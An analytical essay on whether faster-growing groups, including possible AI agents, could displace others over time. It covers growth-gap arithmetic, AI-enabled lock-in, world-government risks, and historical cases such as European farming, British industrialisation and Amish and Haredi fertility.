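Halving the fast group's starting share delays the point at which it holds half of all resources by about 69 years, while halving the gap in growth rates delays it by about 690. The group's log-odds must rise by 6.9 to reach that point. Halving its resources adds only 0.69 to that rise, whereas halving the gap makes the whole rise take twice as long. A campaign that broke up or bought out half of today's growth-minded groups would therefore achieve much less than a modest but lasting tax.

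A one-time setback that destroys half of what the fast group owns delays the group by 69 years, whenever it happens. An early setback destroys less of the world's resources, 0.05% in year 0 compared with 25% in year 691.

Closing the gap freezes the group's share at its current level. If people act in year 231, everyone else keeps 99% of all resources, but if they wait until year 691, everyone else keeps only half. Acting in year 231 would also be easier politically, because a group with 1% of the world's resources can rarely block a law that the rest support, while a group with half probably can. But few people will see any need for such a law while the group owns only 1%.

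A tax could also shrink the fast group's share rather than just freeze it. If a tax starting in year 691 made the group grow 1% a year more slowly than everyone else, its share would return to 0.1% after another 691 years. Late action could therefore work in principle, but it would require a group with half the world's resources to accept centuries of watching its share shrink.

With a gap of 10% a year, everything happens ten times sooner. Halving the starting share then adds only seven years, and people who wanted to stop the fast group at a 1% share would have about two decades to agree on a policy and build the institutions to enforce it.

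### When delay is worth having

Most of the measures in the table only delay the outcome. They narrow the gap between the groups but don't close it, so the fast group's share still approaches 100%.

Delay nevertheless has some value of its own. Adding up everyone else's share over all future years gives

ln(1 + B₀/A₀) / d,

where A₀ is what the fast group holds at the start and B₀ is what everyone else holds. With a start of 0.1% and a gap of 1%, the total is 691 years. In terms of shares, this is as good as owning everything for 691 years and then nothing. Halving the gap doubles the total to about 1,380 years. The extra 690 years are more than 25 generations, which is a great deal to anyone whose concern is for people and communities over the next thousand years or so.

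The 690 years gained by halving the gap matter very little to someone who cares equally about all the time that remains. Assadi warns that even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up into competing states would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth can no longer support life. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a million years is 0.1% of that time, and 690 years is less than a millionth.

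Delay matters more on this longer view if it gives people time to find a permanent solution. Suppose rivals have a 10% chance each century of reaching an agreement that closes the gap for good. If they must do so before the fast group holds half, they have about a 52% chance of succeeding with no other measures. Halving the fast group's starting share raises that chance to 55%, and halving the gap raises it to 77%.

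Assadi gives some reasons to expect coordination to improve. Drawing on the political scientist James Fearon, he explains that rational states can fail to reach a bargain because each has private information about its own strength, or because neither can commit to keeping the bargain. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory accordingly and avoid fighting. But the weaker country may fear that its rival will use the new territory to make further demands.

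Technology might help with both problems. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods that let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else. A country might one day use them to prove that its nuclear weapons could survive a first strike without revealing where they are. Countries could also place large sums in escrow and lose them if they broke an agreement. More speculatively, rivals could jointly build robots that would enforce a treaty automatically.

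A 2015 programming competition, the Underhanded C Contest, showed what could go wrong with jointly built machines. Entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but secretly helped a country cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Assadi concludes that it is too early to be confident that technology will favour transparency over deception.

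He also considers that rivals might have less reason to fight as they get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. But he notes that this is true of present human psychology. Competition could favour agents that never feel they have enough, and delay would then make agreement harder. So people gain from delay only if their ability to reach agreements improves faster than the fast group's power to refuse them.

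### A window that may open and close

For most of history, people had no chance to prevent an evolutionary future. Stone Age foragers couldn't have agreed on a worldwide limit to farming, even if they had wanted one. AI may give people the means to make such a decision last.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out this possibility in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), and Assadi draws on their work. Societies now pass on their values mainly through writing, which always leaves something out. AGI systems could use error-correcting codes to store a detailed record of what their creators valued. They could also respond to physical threats to the computers that held the record, and enforce laws based on it. If their goals drifted, someone could restore an earlier version. A group of people could then choose a direction once and keep to it. Life extension might have a similar effect if it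 let the same leaders stay in power indefinitely.

The same technology could end the opportunity to act, because it would also preserve a bad choice, or a state of affairs that nobody chose. The philosopher William MacAskill develops this argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought. Forethought's summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists developments that could have extremely persistent effects and that he thinks are fairly likely within our lifetimes. They include institutions enforced by AGI, the concentration of global power, space settlement, immortality, newly designed kinds of beings, and lasting changes that people make to themselves.

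Space settlement is the clearest example of why acting early could matter. Another version of the summary, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, argues that the first allocation of star systems would strongly influence the final one, even if owners later traded some systems or gave them away. This assumes that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, since otherwise owners could lose them by force. If that is true, the rule for the first allocation would matter a great deal. Under a rule of first come, first served, most systems would go to whoever expanded fastest. If systems were instead divided in proportion to present wealth, a fast-expanding group with 1% of all wealth would get 1% of them.

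MacAskill also introduces the idea of "lock-in escape velocity". An arrangement that couldn't last forever by its initial means can still do so if it always survives until its supporters have a stronger means of preserving it. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of collapsing in its first century. If the risk stays the same each century, the regime has about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and almost no chance of lasting a hundred. If the risk halves every century, it has a 65% chance of never collapsing.

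Bostrom suggests that a singleton could keep improving its checks on colonists until the chance of defection approached zero. This could answer Assadi's warning about the million-year government, but only if the risk falls quickly enough. If the risk were 20% in the first century, 10% in the second, 6.7% in the third and so on (20% divided by the number of the century), it would approach zero, but the regime would still almost certainly collapse eventually.

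Competition might end the chance to change course even if nobody deliberately locks in a particular future. On the Hear This Idea podcast, Assadi gave two reasons why an evolutionary future might be hard to reverse. First, the people living in it will probably approve of it. Second, the largest social changes in the past came with new ways of producing things, such as farming and industry, so there may be no more changes of that size once people have found the most efficient methods. Both are reasons to act while many people still want something other than growth.

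How soon the window might close is very uncertain. In 2025 MacAskill estimated an over one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would begin within ten years. If it led to explosive technological and industrial growth, he expected many of the mechanisms for persistence to follow in quick succession. Forethought's summary describes him as not very confident that the developments he lists will occur. The rough 2026 estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but doesn't rule out that it will become so within MacAskill's ten-year period.

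The case for lock-in is also incomplete. Cold Takes, the blog behind the "most important century" argument, calls lock-in one of the weakest points in that argument and describes its main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". A reader of MacAskill's summary objected that self-modification and newly designed beings would make the future less stable. The objection has some force, because agents that can change themselves will preserve their values only if they use that ability cautiously. Bostrom similarly argues that new abilities can change what agents want in unpredictable ways.

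If nobody knows when it will be too late to act, or which values deserve to be permanent, people might prefer measures that keep their options open. *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, proposes preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space, slowing the intelligence explosion and making explicitly temporary commitments. A temporary rule only delays displacement, but it can leave later decision-makers in a strong position. If a treaty closed the growth gap for a century and then expired, the fast group would still have only 0.1% of all resources, and people who wanted a permanent rule would still own nearly everything else.

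## The case that prevention is out of reach or does more harm

Assadi thinks it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future, but he also suspects that value erosion may be very hard to stop. He measures tractability as the probability of value erosion if nobody tries to prevent it, minus the probability if people make the best effort they reasonably can. If the two probabilities were 30% and 29%, that effort would reduce the risk by one percentage point.

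He expects action against value erosion to make only a small difference compared with action against more immediate dangers. Value erosion is most worrying if competition shapes history and leaders' decisions matter little. But in that case, a decision to stop value erosion would probably matter little too.

An invented example shows how much this argument proves. Suppose effort lowers the chance of value erosion from 90% to 89% if competition decides nearly everything, and from 20% to 10% if people's choices matter a good deal.

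| Probability that competition decides nearly everything | Value erosion without effort | Value erosion with effort | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 25.8% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 55% | 49.5% | 5.5 points |
| 80% | 76% | 73.2% | 2.8 points |

The more confident someone is that competition decides history, the larger the danger looks and the less they can expect to gain from trying to prevent it, though the gain doesn't fall to zero. If there is an even chance that competition decides history, 5 of the 5.5 points of gain come from the possibility that choices matter, so the case for acting depends mostly on what effort could achieve if they do.

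### Whether past weakness predicts future weakness

The evidence that people can't control competition comes from a past in which they had few means of controlling it. The foragers' failure to stop farming is therefore weak evidence about what states could do when they can negotiate with their rivals and monitor them.

People may also have more control over a single founding decision than over the general course of events. In 1787 John Adams wrote that America's new institutions would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, so it was extremely important to start them correctly. Assadi calls the remark prophetic, though the institutions are still less than 250 years old. The founders chose rules that still constrain the American economy, even though they could not have planned the economy that exists today.

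However, competition helps determine who makes a founding decision. Assadi notes that competition can change what the dominant actors want, so their choice will reflect earlier competition even if they later stop competing and choose freely. A founding decision also has to be maintained, and like any lock-in, it will probably fail eventually unless the risk of losing it keeps falling.

Better coordination could make past failures to coordinate less relevant, but it wouldn't necessarily make early action more useful. Some futurists expect AGI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by sharing their code and binding themselves to agreements. Assadi doubts this because systems built like today's neural networks may not understand their own workings much better than people understand their brains. If the futurists are right, value erosion is unlikely whether or not anyone acts now, so early action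 would still make little difference. Early action matters most if rivals will become able to agree but would agree too late without it.

### Hanson's doubts about design

Hanson doubts that even a successful founding decision would last. In *Will Design Escape Selection?* he accepts that plans have often changed the details of history, but he thinks competition among species, cultures, empires, firms and political factions explains most of its overall trends. People still tend to imagine good futures as the work of planners. H. G. Wells, for example, attributed the dystopia of *The Time Machine* to selection and the utopia of *Things to Come* to conscious planning.

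Hanson attributes this preference to our forager ancestors, who he thinks made important decisions by consensus and didn't compete openly. He believes that rising wealth has revived their attitudes. One reader replied that foragers left no written records and that the little evidence available suggests the opposite. Hanson's main objection, which doesn't depend on this history, is that the complex structures people build to overrule competition consistently decay, a process he calls rot. He thinks a world government strong enough to manage competition would probably forbid interstellar colonies, since they would threaten its control. It would then slowly decay, and civilization would collapse with it.

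Hanson's evidence for decay, in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), comes from several fields. As programmers keep adding features to a large software system, its parts become tangled, until changes are so expensive that someone writes a replacement from scratch. Laws become tangled too, although rulers sometimes simplify them, as the emperor Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly, industries dominated by very few firms innovate much less, and empires rise and fall. In 2023 Hanson added a reference to research by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which he says shows that ancient states decayed with time.

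Not all of this applies to a world government. Slow growth harms an old firm mainly because its rivals take its customers, and a world government would have no rivals. Hanson also cites a finding that older firms are no more likely to die than younger ones. Tangled laws and software are more worrying, because they get worse even without a competitor. The decay usually ends when something new replaces the old system, and a world government might prevent anyone from building a replacement.

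Hanson leaves open whether global institutions would resemble a single ageing firm or an industry that keeps renewing itself, and he asks whether simple, modular ones would decay less. One reader suggested that a world government should deal with planet-wide threats, guarantee human rights and leave nearly everything else to others. That seems a sensible way to slow the decay, but a government that also had to find and restrain growth-minded groups everywhere might not be able to stay so simple.

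### When competition is too weak

In recent work, Hanson also worries that weak competition is itself dangerous. He regards culture as a process of natural selection in which people copy one another's behaviour. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a summary by another writer, quotes him as saying that this process works only with enough variety and selection pressure. The amount needed depends on how fast the environment changes and how fast cultures change for internal reasons. With too little variety or selection pressure, cultures drift into habits that make them less likely to survive.

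Hanson thinks the modern world has made all of these conditions worse. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, which then largely merged into a single global elite culture. Wealth, health and peace mean that cultures rarely die. The economy doubles in less than 20 years, and people admire activists who change their culture for reasons unrelated to survival. In *Our Eight Great Contests*, Hanson suggests that this drift is a plausible cause of falling fertility. He expects such trends to bring down our civilization and others with quite different values to replace it.

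A person might not care whether a habit helps a culture survive, so long as it serves some other goal. Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* (2025) that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants their descendants to achieve something must first make sure there will be descendants. This is a serious problem for plans to protect eudaemonic agents by suppressing their competitors, because a population can shrink even without rivals. If women had 1.5 children each when 2.1 were needed to keep numbers steady, the population would fall to about 3.5% of its original size in ten generations.

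But a civilization without rivals only needs to survive, which is much easier than growing as fast as possible. It could keep many habits that Hanson considers maladaptive if it corrected the few that threatened its survival. Longer lives or digital minds could also make low birth rates less dangerous.

Hanson himself now favours some deliberate control. In *The End Of Culture* (2026), he sets aside two remedies as terrible or infeasible: a collapse that would restore the harsh conditions of the past, and the division of the world into many isolated societies. He says the most promising remedies left are versions of "deliberate steering" to replace accidental variation and selection, but he thinks this requires three big achievements, none of them easy. In October 2026, he introduced a post called *Directed Culture Trials* with a warning that civilizations may go on falling and rising indefinitely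 unless people find new ways to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation.

Hanson therefore doesn't think all steering is hopeless. He wants to steer cultures towards habits that help them survive, whereas Bostrom wants to protect worthwhile activities that competition would eliminate. But both plans require people to choose a direction for a whole civilization and keep to it, so if Hanson's could work despite decay, decay alone can't show that Bostrom's would fail.

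### A government nobody can leave

A world government that didn't last would at least leave people free to try something else, but Caplan worries about one that did. In a passage Assadi quotes from *The Totalitarian Threat*, he describes a global totalitarian state as the worst case for human freedom. Its rulers would see no foreign country where people lived better. They couldn't borrow ideas from freer societies, but they wouldn't need to, since no rival could overtake them.

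Such a regime might even benefit from stagnation. Caplan observes that rulers who want to stay in power can more easily follow the rule "Avoid all change" than work out which changes threaten them. Past totalitarian states had to modernise or fall behind their neighbours, and modernising could weaken their control.

Hanson expects decay to bring down a world government eventually, whereas Caplan thinks stagnation could help a totalitarian one survive. Both could be right if the decay were very slow. A bad government might then remain in power long after a rival, if it had one, would have replaced it, and people would suffer both the tyranny and the eventual collapse.

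People who live under a bad national government can sometimes emigrate. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* argues that a world government would remove this option, and that voters would understand its policies even less than they understand their own countries' policies. The argument is weaker against a treaty that limits a few dangerous activities, because countries could still differ in most other ways. Assadi suggests that it may be more promising to promote cooperation among states than a world government, but notes that a world government could bring large benefits, including protection against other global dangers.

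### Stopping rivals before they are strong

The table in the previous section showed why people might want to act while a fast-growing group is still small. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith is troubled by what this could involve, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A society that feared power-maximizing agents might forbid anyone to create them. It might also limit reproduction, space settlement, technological progress and military power to keep such agents from growing strong.

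Authorities would often have to act on predictions about agents that had done nothing wrong. Suppose one new agent in 1,000 would become dangerous, and a test correctly identifies 99% of the dangerous agents and 99% of the harmless ones. Of 100,000 new agents, the test would flag 99 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the flagged agents would be harmless. The test would also miss one dangerous agent. If that agent could copy itself and keep growing faster than everyone else, suppressing every flagged agent would not solve the problem.

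Carlsmith is also unsure that such control is possible. It would have to deal with internal conflicts and unforeseen changes in the environment. Selection happens at many levels, from individual minds to institutions, and it is unclear whether all of them would need to be controlled. Agents may also come to value power for its own sake after seeking it for other reasons. Yet people would want their society to keep learning and growing, so forbidding change would sacrifice some of what control is meant to protect.

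Even if the controls worked, the regime running them might be incompetent or tyrannical. Supporters of central control tend to picture their favourite version of it. Carlsmith compares a milder failure to a guild or monopoly that serves its customers badly and keeps newcomers out. Experiments would stop, and people would miss much of what they hoped to discover about living well.

The best reply is that some of this control may be necessary anyway. Carlsmith gives the examples of agents that want to cause suffering and technologies that could let almost anyone destroy everything. A society that already policed these might need few additional powers to restrain power-maximizing agents. A member of his audience suggested banning only the most dangerous value systems. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if the dangerous range were narrow, but said people would first have to consider all the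 other ways good values might be at a disadvantage.

Another questioner thought Carlsmith's conclusion sounded like what liberal democracies have already done by placing targeted limits on capitalism. Carlsmith largely agreed and said the true answer is sometimes boring. The democracies' experience is a useful precedent for limited controls, but they have always had foreign rivals and citizens who could leave, and a world government would have neither.

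### How bad a competitive future would be

The risks of control are easier to accept if unrestrained competition would destroy nearly everything of value. Carlsmith worries that it would, because when agents push hard towards one goal, anything only loosely connected to it tends to disappear. But consciousness, cooperation and variety would survive if they were useful enough to competitors.

The case that competition would preserve consciousness is perhaps the strongest, since competitors would need intelligent minds and any sufficiently intelligent mind may be conscious. But nobody knows whether all such minds would be conscious, and a conscious life can still be miserable. Carlsmith is less hopeful that competition would preserve pleasure. He also doubts that whatever works well must be beautiful, and gives missiles as a counterexample.

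Competitors can also gain from cooperating, though they have little reason to cooperate with the weak. One questioner suggested that AI would work as markets do, where firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the money behind them. A company making staples and another making paper clips could trade profitably even if neither contained a conscious being.

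A competitive world might at least be varied, as Millidge's example of plankton suggests. Carlsmith adds that there may be no single ranking of competitors, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The result might resemble nature, which some people find wonderful and others appalling. But it would still have wars, and a wide variety of weapons would do little to make up for them.

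Assadi similarly argues that the present contains many good things even though it is largely a product of evolution. He adds that fitness and goodness are different properties, so it would be strange to assume they always go together.

How good the competitive future would be determines how much risk of tyranny is worth taking. Score the intended regime at 100, the competitive future at C and tyranny at B. Suppose an attempt at control produces the intended regime with probability p and tyranny with probability t, and otherwise changes nothing. The attempt is worthwhile on average if

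p · (100 − C) > t · (C − B).

The table gives the smallest ratio of p to t that would justify it.

| Value of the competitive future | If tyranny is worth 0 | If tyranny is worth −100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 3 |
| 90 | 9 | 19 |

Someone who expects competition to leave almost nothing of value could support an attempt to prevent this even if it were several times more likely to end in an empty tyranny than to succeed. If they instead expected competition to produce a world nearly as good as the intended one, success would need to be at least nine times as likely as tyranny. Carlsmith favours substantial limits, at least on power-maximizing agents, but gives no probabilities for tyranny or success. Without them, nobody can tell whether the odds justify a particular plan.

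### Which early actions help

Even someone who accepts all the reasons for acting early might not know what to do. In *But is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, David Manheim (2025) argues that improving the long-term future is much less tractable than reducing existential risk. He points to the complexity of long-term developments, the lack of evidence about what changes them, and the difficulty of finding measures that work in many different circumstances.

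Assadi likewise says that humanity would need far more knowledge and better coordination to choose its future. He gives an example of how forecasters can miss what matters. In the year 600, someone who wondered whether a single state would come to control the Middle East and North Africa would have considered the Persian and Byzantine empires but not Islam, which did not yet exist.

Uncertainty about whether a measure helps or harms greatly reduces its expected benefit. If a policy has a 55% chance of lowering the risk of value erosion by one percentage point and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a tenth of a percentage point.

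The best reply is to begin with measures that don't require a detailed forecast. A temporary limit on claims to space, for example, could be useful whether the fastest-growing group turned out to be a state, a company or a population of digital minds. People could drop it if they later decided it did more harm than good. Research into which measures help is also worth more when the answer is so uncertain. But this reply supports modest, reversible steps much better than it supports a permanent world government, and modest steps may not be enough if the growth gap is large.

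### Unrestrained aliens

A civilization that gave up competition might eventually meet aliens that had not. A member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether that possibility makes restraint pointless. Carlsmith accepted that a civilization that met fully grown power-maximizing aliens would lose or end up in wasteful arms races with them. Assadi credits Lukas Finnveden with a related point, that the problem of controlling competition returns whenever civilizations from different planets meet. Assadi leaves the issue out of his paper to limit its scope, not because he thinks it unimportant.

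Carlsmith replies that there may be no aliens to meet. He thinks the simplest explanation for why we see none is that life is extremely rare and the universe very large. He knows of the elaborate argument for "grabby aliens", civilizations that expand and take over whatever they reach, but he gives more weight to the simpler explanation, while admitting that he could be wrong.

Restraint also need not leave a civilization weak against outside rivals, because it could forbid its members to outgrow one another while still settling space and preparing its defences. The objection is much stronger against the kind of world government Hanson expects, which would forbid interstellar colonies to protect its own control. It would have few resources and no distant settlements if rivals arrived.

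Abandoning restraint would not necessarily save what people value, either. If humans had to become power-maximizing agents to defeat such aliens, the universe would still go to agents much like the ones they had feared. The possibility of aliens is therefore a good reason to keep expanding and maintain defences, but a weaker reason to allow unlimited competition at home.

### Suffering without competition

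Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, argues, mainly in *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), that ending Darwinian competition would probably not end suffering. A government without rivals could still be cruel or indifferent. It might create digital minds that suffered while they worked, or run painful experiments out of curiosity. The Sentience Institute, which studies the treatment of animals and digital minds, similarly lists harm from intent separately from harm from evolution.

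A supporter of control could reply that it at least gives someone the power to stop suffering. If making workers miserable raised output even slightly, a competitor who refused would lose ground to those who did it. A world authority could forbid the practice everywhere without fear of being overtaken. This is an advantage only if the authority wants to use that power. People whose main aim is to reduce suffering therefore have more reason to care about who would control the future than about whether competition ends.

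## How fast past displacements ran

Hanson's timetable requires a growth gap that lasts a thousand years or more, and a takeover within decades requires a gap of at least 10% a year. The histories of farming, British industry and religious groups with large families give some idea of how large such gaps have been and what closes them. The log-odds formula in section one gives the gap in each case from the dates and shares.

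### Farming in Europe

Farmers from Anatolia reached Greece by about 6500 BC, and farming reached Britain, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, around 4000 BC. The frontier therefore advanced by about a kilometre a year. Archaeologists who fit a line to radiocarbon dates from many sites get speeds between 0.6 and 1.3 kilometres a year. If farmers went from 1% to 99% of Europe's population over those 2,500 years, their numbers grew faster than the rest of the population's by about 0.4% a year.

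The gap at the frontier was larger. In the 1970s the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza applied an equation that R. A. Fisher had devised for the spread of an advantageous gene:

v = 2√(rD).

Here v is the speed of the frontier, r is the farmers' yearly growth rate where land is still plentiful, and D measures how far families move. If grown children settled 40 kilometres from their birthplace and a generation lasted 25 years, D is 40²/(4 × 25), or 16 square kilometres a year. A frontier speed of one kilometre a year then gives an r of about 1.6%. A population grows that fast when couples raise three children to adulthood instead of two. At that rate, farmers in a single valley would go from 1% to 99% of the population in about 600 years if the number of foragers stayed the same. The continent took four times as long because farmers behind the frontier had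 filled their land and their population had stopped growing. The estimate of r is rough because it depends on the square of the speed, and the range of measured speeds gives values from 0.6% to 2.6%.

Farming could have spread because farmers multiplied or because foragers copied them. Robert Sokal and colleagues (1991) compared gene frequencies in modern Europeans with the dates farming reached each region. The two were correlated even after allowing for geographic distance, as one would expect if farmers brought their genes with them. Assadi cites this study for his claim that competition between communities drove the change, though he calls that only a plausible interpretation of the study.

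Ancient DNA has since greatly strengthened the case for migration. The first farmers in central Europe descended almost entirely from people in Anatolia, and those in Britain mostly did too. Foragers' descendants later married into farming communities, and forager ancestry recovered in many regions, often to between a tenth and a third. In the Near East, by contrast, early farmers in Anatolia, the Levant and Iran differed greatly from one another genetically and descended mainly from local foragers, so farming there probably spread largely by imitation. Foraging nearly disappeared whether farming spread by migration or imitation, even though foragers' genes survived.

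From around 2400 BC, newcomers with ancestry from the Eurasian steppe displaced the farmers in turn, replacing about 90% of Britain's gene pool within a few hundred years. For the newcomers' share to rise from 1% to 90% in 300 years, their population would have had to grow about 2.3% a year faster than the farmers', although continued immigration could account for part of that gap. The newcomers also farmed, so farming continued despite the displacement.

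Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, according to the skeletal studies that Assadi cites. They could still outnumber foragers because farming produced more food from the same land, which supported more people who could fight for it. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. The physiologist and historian Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

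It is hard to see how anyone could have prevented the spread of farming. It took about a hundred generations, and a band of foragers knew only its own stretch of the frontier. Farmers who regretted the change could not easily go back once there were more of them than wild food could support. Foragers could sometimes delay it. Farmers were living in northern Germany before 5000 BC, yet people on the Danish coast, where fish and shellfish were plentiful, kept foraging for another thousand years. An observer in 4500 BC might have thought that the gap in population growth between farmers and foragers had closed for good.

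### Britain's industrial rise

Assadi's figures for Britain's share of world output, which rise from about 1% to about 15%, are hard to reconcile with the standard estimates. Those come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, who estimated past output at comparable prices, and researchers at the Maddison Project continue to revise them. In Maddison's own figures, Britain's share peaked at about 9%.

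| Year | Britain's share of world output | Growth gap since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 0.5% a year |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 0.5% |
| 1870 | 9.0% | 1.2% |
| 1913 | 8.2% | −0.2% |
| 1950 | 6.5% | −0.7% |
| 1973 | 4.2% | −2.0% |
| 2008 | 2.8% | −1.2% |

The early figures involve a good deal of guesswork, but Britain seems to have last had 1% of world output around 1500, long before the steam engine. Its share had nearly tripled by 1700. The industrial revolution roughly tripled it again, but made Britain's output grow more than 1% a year faster than the world's for only about half a century.

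This weakens the analogies that Assadi and Davidson draw with AI. Between 1700 and 1870, the ratio of Britain's output to everyone else's rose 3.3-fold. Davidson's eightfold increase requires starting around 1500. If a country with a quarter of world output repeated the 3.3-fold rise, its share would reach only about 52%. Assadi's country, which starts with 15%, would reach about 37%, not 95%.

Britain's lead in manufacturing was larger. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated that its share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9% in 1750 to 22.9% in 1880, which implies that its output grew 2.1% a year faster than the rest of the world's. By 1913 the share had fallen to 13.6%, which implies that after 1880 its output grew 1.9% a year slower than the rest of the world's.

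The British government tried to prevent this. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Neither ban worked well. Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, left for America in 1789 and built spinning machines there from memory. Later, British engineers and investors helped build railways in many of the countries that became Britain's rivals. The followers could copy methods that already worked, and some, such as the United States and Germany, had more people and land to use them on. If Britain had kept its gap of 1.2% a year, it would have held half of world output by about 2066.

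Imitation therefore ended Britain's relative rise within about a century, but it did not help the hand-weavers. Countries kept or regained their shares by building their own factories, and in doing so they gave up much of their older way of life. Copying productive methods protects a group's share of resources, but it protects what the group values only if the group can adopt those methods without the changes in way of life that came with them.

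### Amish and Haredi growth

The Amish, a Christian group who live mainly in the rural United States and reject cars, are a clear living example of a small group growing much faster than the population around it. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* puts their North American population at 421,200, up from about 318,390 in 2017. Cory Anderson, who studies Amish populations, told Penn State that a typical Amish woman has 6.1 children. At least about 85% of Amish children join the church as adults.

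Almost none of the Amish growth comes from conversion. Anderson and Stephanie Thiehoff searched for converts in directories covering about 90% of the Amish, and Amish America summarises their findings in *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century*. Many of the converts later left.

The Amish population doubles roughly every 20 years, as is usually claimed, but its growth may be slowing. Holmes, in *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000*, gives totals of about 5,000 in 1900 and 177,910 in 2000, or growth of 3.6% a year. Growth has averaged 3.3% a year since 2000 and 3.1% since 2017. It was 2.5% in the latest year, though one year's estimate may easily be off.

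Some estimates of Amish growth rely on counts of church districts, as Donnermeyer (2015) points out in *Doubling Time and Population Increase of the Amish*. Since 2017 the number of districts has grown by 3.7% a year, faster than the number of people, because the average district has shrunk from 135 people to 128. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* counts 200 districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, which also gives 3.7% a year. Still, *How Do I Count Thee?* compared growth in settlements, households, districts and ordained men, and found that most of these doubled in 20 years, give or take a few.

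The table shows when the Amish would make up half the population if their growth never changed and the number of other people stayed constant.

| Amish growth a year | Doubling time | Years until half the US population | Years until half the world's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 20 years | 190 | 290 |
| 3.1% (average since 2017) | 22 years | 220 | 320 |
| 2.5% (latest year) | 28 years | 270 | 400 |

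If the Amish became a majority of the population, they would not necessarily own a majority of resources. If the average Amish person owned half as much as the average non-Amish person, the Amish population would have to double once more before they owned that majority, which would take another 20 to 28 years.

The Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, start from a much larger share in Israel, about 14% of the population. They grow by about 4% a year, which doubles their number in under 18 years. Perhaps a tenth to a fifth of those raised Haredi leave, but the community also attracts newcomers from the rest of Jewish society. In 2017 Israel's statistics bureau projected that Haredim would be 32% of the population by 2065. This implies that they grow about 2.7 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the population, and if that continued, they would become a majority in the early 2090s.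 But Haredi fertility has already fallen from about 7.5 children per woman in the early 2000s to about 6.4.

Birth rates in groups like these have fallen sharply before. Bostrom's example of cultural selection for large families is the Hutterites, a communal Christian group whose women averaged nine children in the mid-twentieth century, but Hutterite families have since become much smaller. Quebec's Catholics had large families for generations, and women in the province still averaged about four children in the late 1950s. By the early 1970s, fertility there was below replacement. This decline required almost nobody to leave Quebec or convert, because people continued to identify as Catholic while having fewer children.

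### Whether high fertility is passed on

In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) expect low fertility to correct itself. People from large families make up a disproportionate share of the next generation, and they tend to have slightly more children themselves. In one Danish cohort, people with four or more siblings made up 8.8% of the group but accounted for 15.1% of births.

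Their model adds this tendency to the United Nations' population projections. In each generation,

rise in average fertility = h² × (θ − f),

where f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the size of the family in which the average child grows up, and h² is the heritability of fertility, the fraction of its variation that genes explain. If family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, as Collins and Page assume, θ is always exactly f + 1. With a heritability of 0.3, fertility in countries that already have small families therefore rises by 0.3 children every 30 years. Collins and Page project that world fertility would be 2.21 in 2100 instead of 1.82, and world population 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

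A heritability of 0.3 might be too high for this purpose, although it is in the middle of the range from twin and family studies. Fisher found in 1930 that a woman had 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had, and he inferred a heritability of 0.4. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* links each additional sibling to only about 4% higher fertility, or 0.08 of a child for someone who would otherwise have two. By Fisher's reasoning, heritability would then be about 0.16, which would halve the rise.

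Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, object that a high-fertility group can shrink even if it has more children than it needs to replace itself. Let F be the number of daughters per woman in the group, with 1 as replacement, and p the fraction of children who keep their parents' behaviour. If nobody joins from outside, the group grows only when

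p × F > 1.

In one example, women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters stay in the group. Other women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those join the high-fertility group. Although daughters behave much like their mothers, the population eventually shrinks by about 1.3% per generation.

The Amish pass this test easily. Their fertility is about 2.9 times replacement and their retention is 85%, which multiply to about 2.5. They would keep growing unless retention fell below about 34%, or fertility fell below about 2.5 children per woman while retention stayed at 85%.

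Arenberg and colleagues also doubt that high fertility will last. In 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined, women born more recently had fewer children by age 30 than women born earlier. The same was true in all 16 groups they defined within India by region, religion, education and type of settlement. In the United States, both religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children over their lifetimes than their counterparts born in the 1940s.

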